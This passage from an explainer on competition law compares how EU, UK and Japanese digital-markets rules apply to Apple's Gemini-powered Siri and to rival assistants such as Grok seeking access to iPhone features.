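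Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had a "constructive" call around the end of June, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. The call did not lead to a quick agreement. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in early October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought a further delay of about five months was the best case. Gurman also saw the delay as a way for Apple to pressure the Commission.

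The DMA does not restrict Google's supply of models to Apple, but the dispute over access has kept iPhones in 27 countries from getting the assistant developed with the help of those models.

### Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must have "substantial, entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance" in that activity, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. The status does not imply wrongdoing and changes nothing by itself, but it allows the CMA to write rules for that one company, called conduct requirements.

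On 22 October 2025 the CMA gave Apple and Google strategic market status for their mobile platforms, for five years. The platforms consist of operating systems, app distribution, browsers and browser engines. Google had received the same status for its search service earlier that month.

Gemini falls mostly outside these designations. When the CMA designated Google's search service, it included the AI summaries and AI Mode in Google Search but left out the Gemini chatbot and said it would keep the chatbot's exclusion under review. The mobile designation covers the Android functions that the Gemini app uses but does not cover Google's business of supplying models to Apple.

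In July 2025, the CMA (2025) promised to explore what AI services such as voice assistants would need to compete on phones. It has done little about these services since. In February 2026, Apple offered voluntary commitments, including a process for developers to request access to iOS features. The CMA accepted the final version in April and says it will move to formal requirements if the commitments do not work.

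The CMA's *Apple's mobile platform*, a record of the case that runs to December 2026, lists no measure on assistants. The CMA has concentrated on contactless payments and on letting apps send customers elsewhere to pay. Even on contactless payments, a stated priority, it took 15 months to go from publishing a plan to consulting on a specific rule. The British system can adapt to new products more easily than the EU's fixed list, but so far it has not been faster.

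### Japan

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect on 18 December 2025, less than four weeks before the Gemini deal. The Japan Fair Trade Commission enforces it against Apple and Google. The law covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, but does not list assistants separately.

One of its rules makes it easier to change defaults. iPhone owners in Japan now see screens for choosing a browser and a search engine, and can change their default navigation app and app marketplace in Settings, as 9to5Mac reported. Under another rule, the maker of an operating system may not stop other companies from using the system's functions as effectively as the maker's own software does. There are exceptions for security, privacy and child protection.

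The law has already affected the iPhone's side button, which owners in Japan can assign to a voice assistant other than Siri, according to MacRumors' *Japan App Store Gets Alternative Marketplaces, Third-Party Payments and More* (2025). MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Lets iPhone Users in Japan Replace Siri With Third-Party Assistants* (2025) reports that Apple limits the option to people who are in Japan and have a Japanese Apple account.

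The replacement is more limited than Siri. The button opens the rival's app, which then has to start listening. According to *iOS 26.2*, a blog post about the feature, the user apparently ends up inside that app, whereas Siri works on top of whatever is already on the screen. Rivals also seem unable to set a wake phrase.

Apple prefers Japan's law to the European one. According to 9to5Mac, it complained that similar changes in Europe had brought pornography apps to the iPhone. Japan was not among the places where Apple said in June that it would hold back Siri AI. Japan has therefore got a modest change quickly, while the Commission has asked for much more and not yet got it.

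### Grok and the side button

SpaceXAI might want an iPhone owner to be able to press the side button, say "tell Anna I'm late and order a taxi", and have Grok send the message and book the car. Grok would need access to the button and permission to act inside two other apps.

| | European Union | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order Apple to allow it | European Commission | CMA | Japan Fair Trade Commission |
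| Opening Grok with the button | Article 6(7) probably requires it | Would need a new conduct requirement | Apple already allows it |
| Acting inside other apps | The Commission says rivals must get what Siri AI gets | Would need a new conduct requirement | The rule on equal access may require it |
| Main obstacle | Apple is withholding Siri AI | The CMA has not made assistants a priority | Apple may rely on the security and privacy exceptions |

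In the EU, SpaceXAI would first request access through Apple's process, which the Commission has ordered Apple to document better and run on a predictable timetable. If Apple refused, SpaceXAI could complain to the Commission or sue in a national court. The Commission could then open proceedings like those on Android, which take about six months, or a slower investigation that can end in a fine.

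Withholding Siri AI in Europe probably only partly protects Apple from having to open iPhone features to competing assistants. The older Siri is still on European iPhones and opens with the side button, so Apple arguably has to let competitors use the button now. According to heise online's *Instead of Siri*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Apple was preparing to let EU customers replace Siri. Apple then released the side-button option only in Japan. SpaceXAI has a weaker claim to operate the messaging and taxi apps while Apple's own assistant cannot do so in Europe.

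In Britain, SpaceXAI can make a request under Apple's commitments, which Apple has to consider fairly but does not have to grant. To require Apple to grant it, the CMA would have to propose a rule, consult on it and show that it was proportionate.

In Japan, Grok could take over the button today if SpaceXAI adapts its app, but sending Anna's message is harder. SpaceXAI could argue that because Siri can act in apps on iOS, Apple must let Grok do the same. Apple would probably answer that the access is unsafe. The Japan Fair Trade Commission has published no decision that settles the argument.

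Grok's position is much clearer on Android phones in the EU, where Google must let it do the whole task by August 2027 if it passes certification.

### One supplier behind both phone systems

None of the three laws limits how many phone systems one company may supply with AI models. They regulate the companies that stand between users and other businesses, and in the Gemini deal that company is Apple. If the Commission designated Siri, Apple would have the new duties, and Google could keep supplying the models.

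However important a company's AI is, the EU can designate the company as a gatekeeper only if its product fits a listed category, such as search engines or virtual assistants, according to a white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre. A model that works under Siri's name doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Cloud computing is a listed category, and Google hosts Apple's most capable model, but the Commission's current investigations concern Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Open Markets Institute has asked the Commission to consider adding foundation models as a category, which would address Musk's complaint more directly than any current rule.

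Britain's CMA has more freedom to act, because it can investigate almost any digital activity in which a company may have entrenched power. It could in principle examine the supply of models to phone makers and write rules for Google. But its investigation of the mobile platforms took nine months, and it would need evidence that Google's power in models was likely to last. That would be difficult to show while OpenAI and Anthropic are competing strongly. Japan would probably have to change its law to regulate the supply of models.

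Ordinary competition law still applies in all three places, so a regulator could act if Google had used an exclusive contract or its search payments to win Apple's business, but it would need the kind of proof that the newer laws were meant to make unnecessary.

Access rules can still make Apple's choice of supplier less important. If iPhone owners could give Grok or ChatGPT the same powers as Siri, a decline in Gemini's quality would affect only the people who stayed with Siri. The Android order guarantees rivals equal use of Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone. This will help start-ups that cannot afford to build such a model, but it may also make some of Google's competitors depend on Google for part of their product. The order also lets rivals install their own models on equal terms.

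In June, a Commission spokesperson said that exempting Apple would leave no AI agent with an equal chance on the iPhone except Siri AI, "by the way, powered by Google". The spokesperson was arguing for making Apple open the iPhone, and the Commission has not accused Google of breaking any rule by supplying Siri's models.
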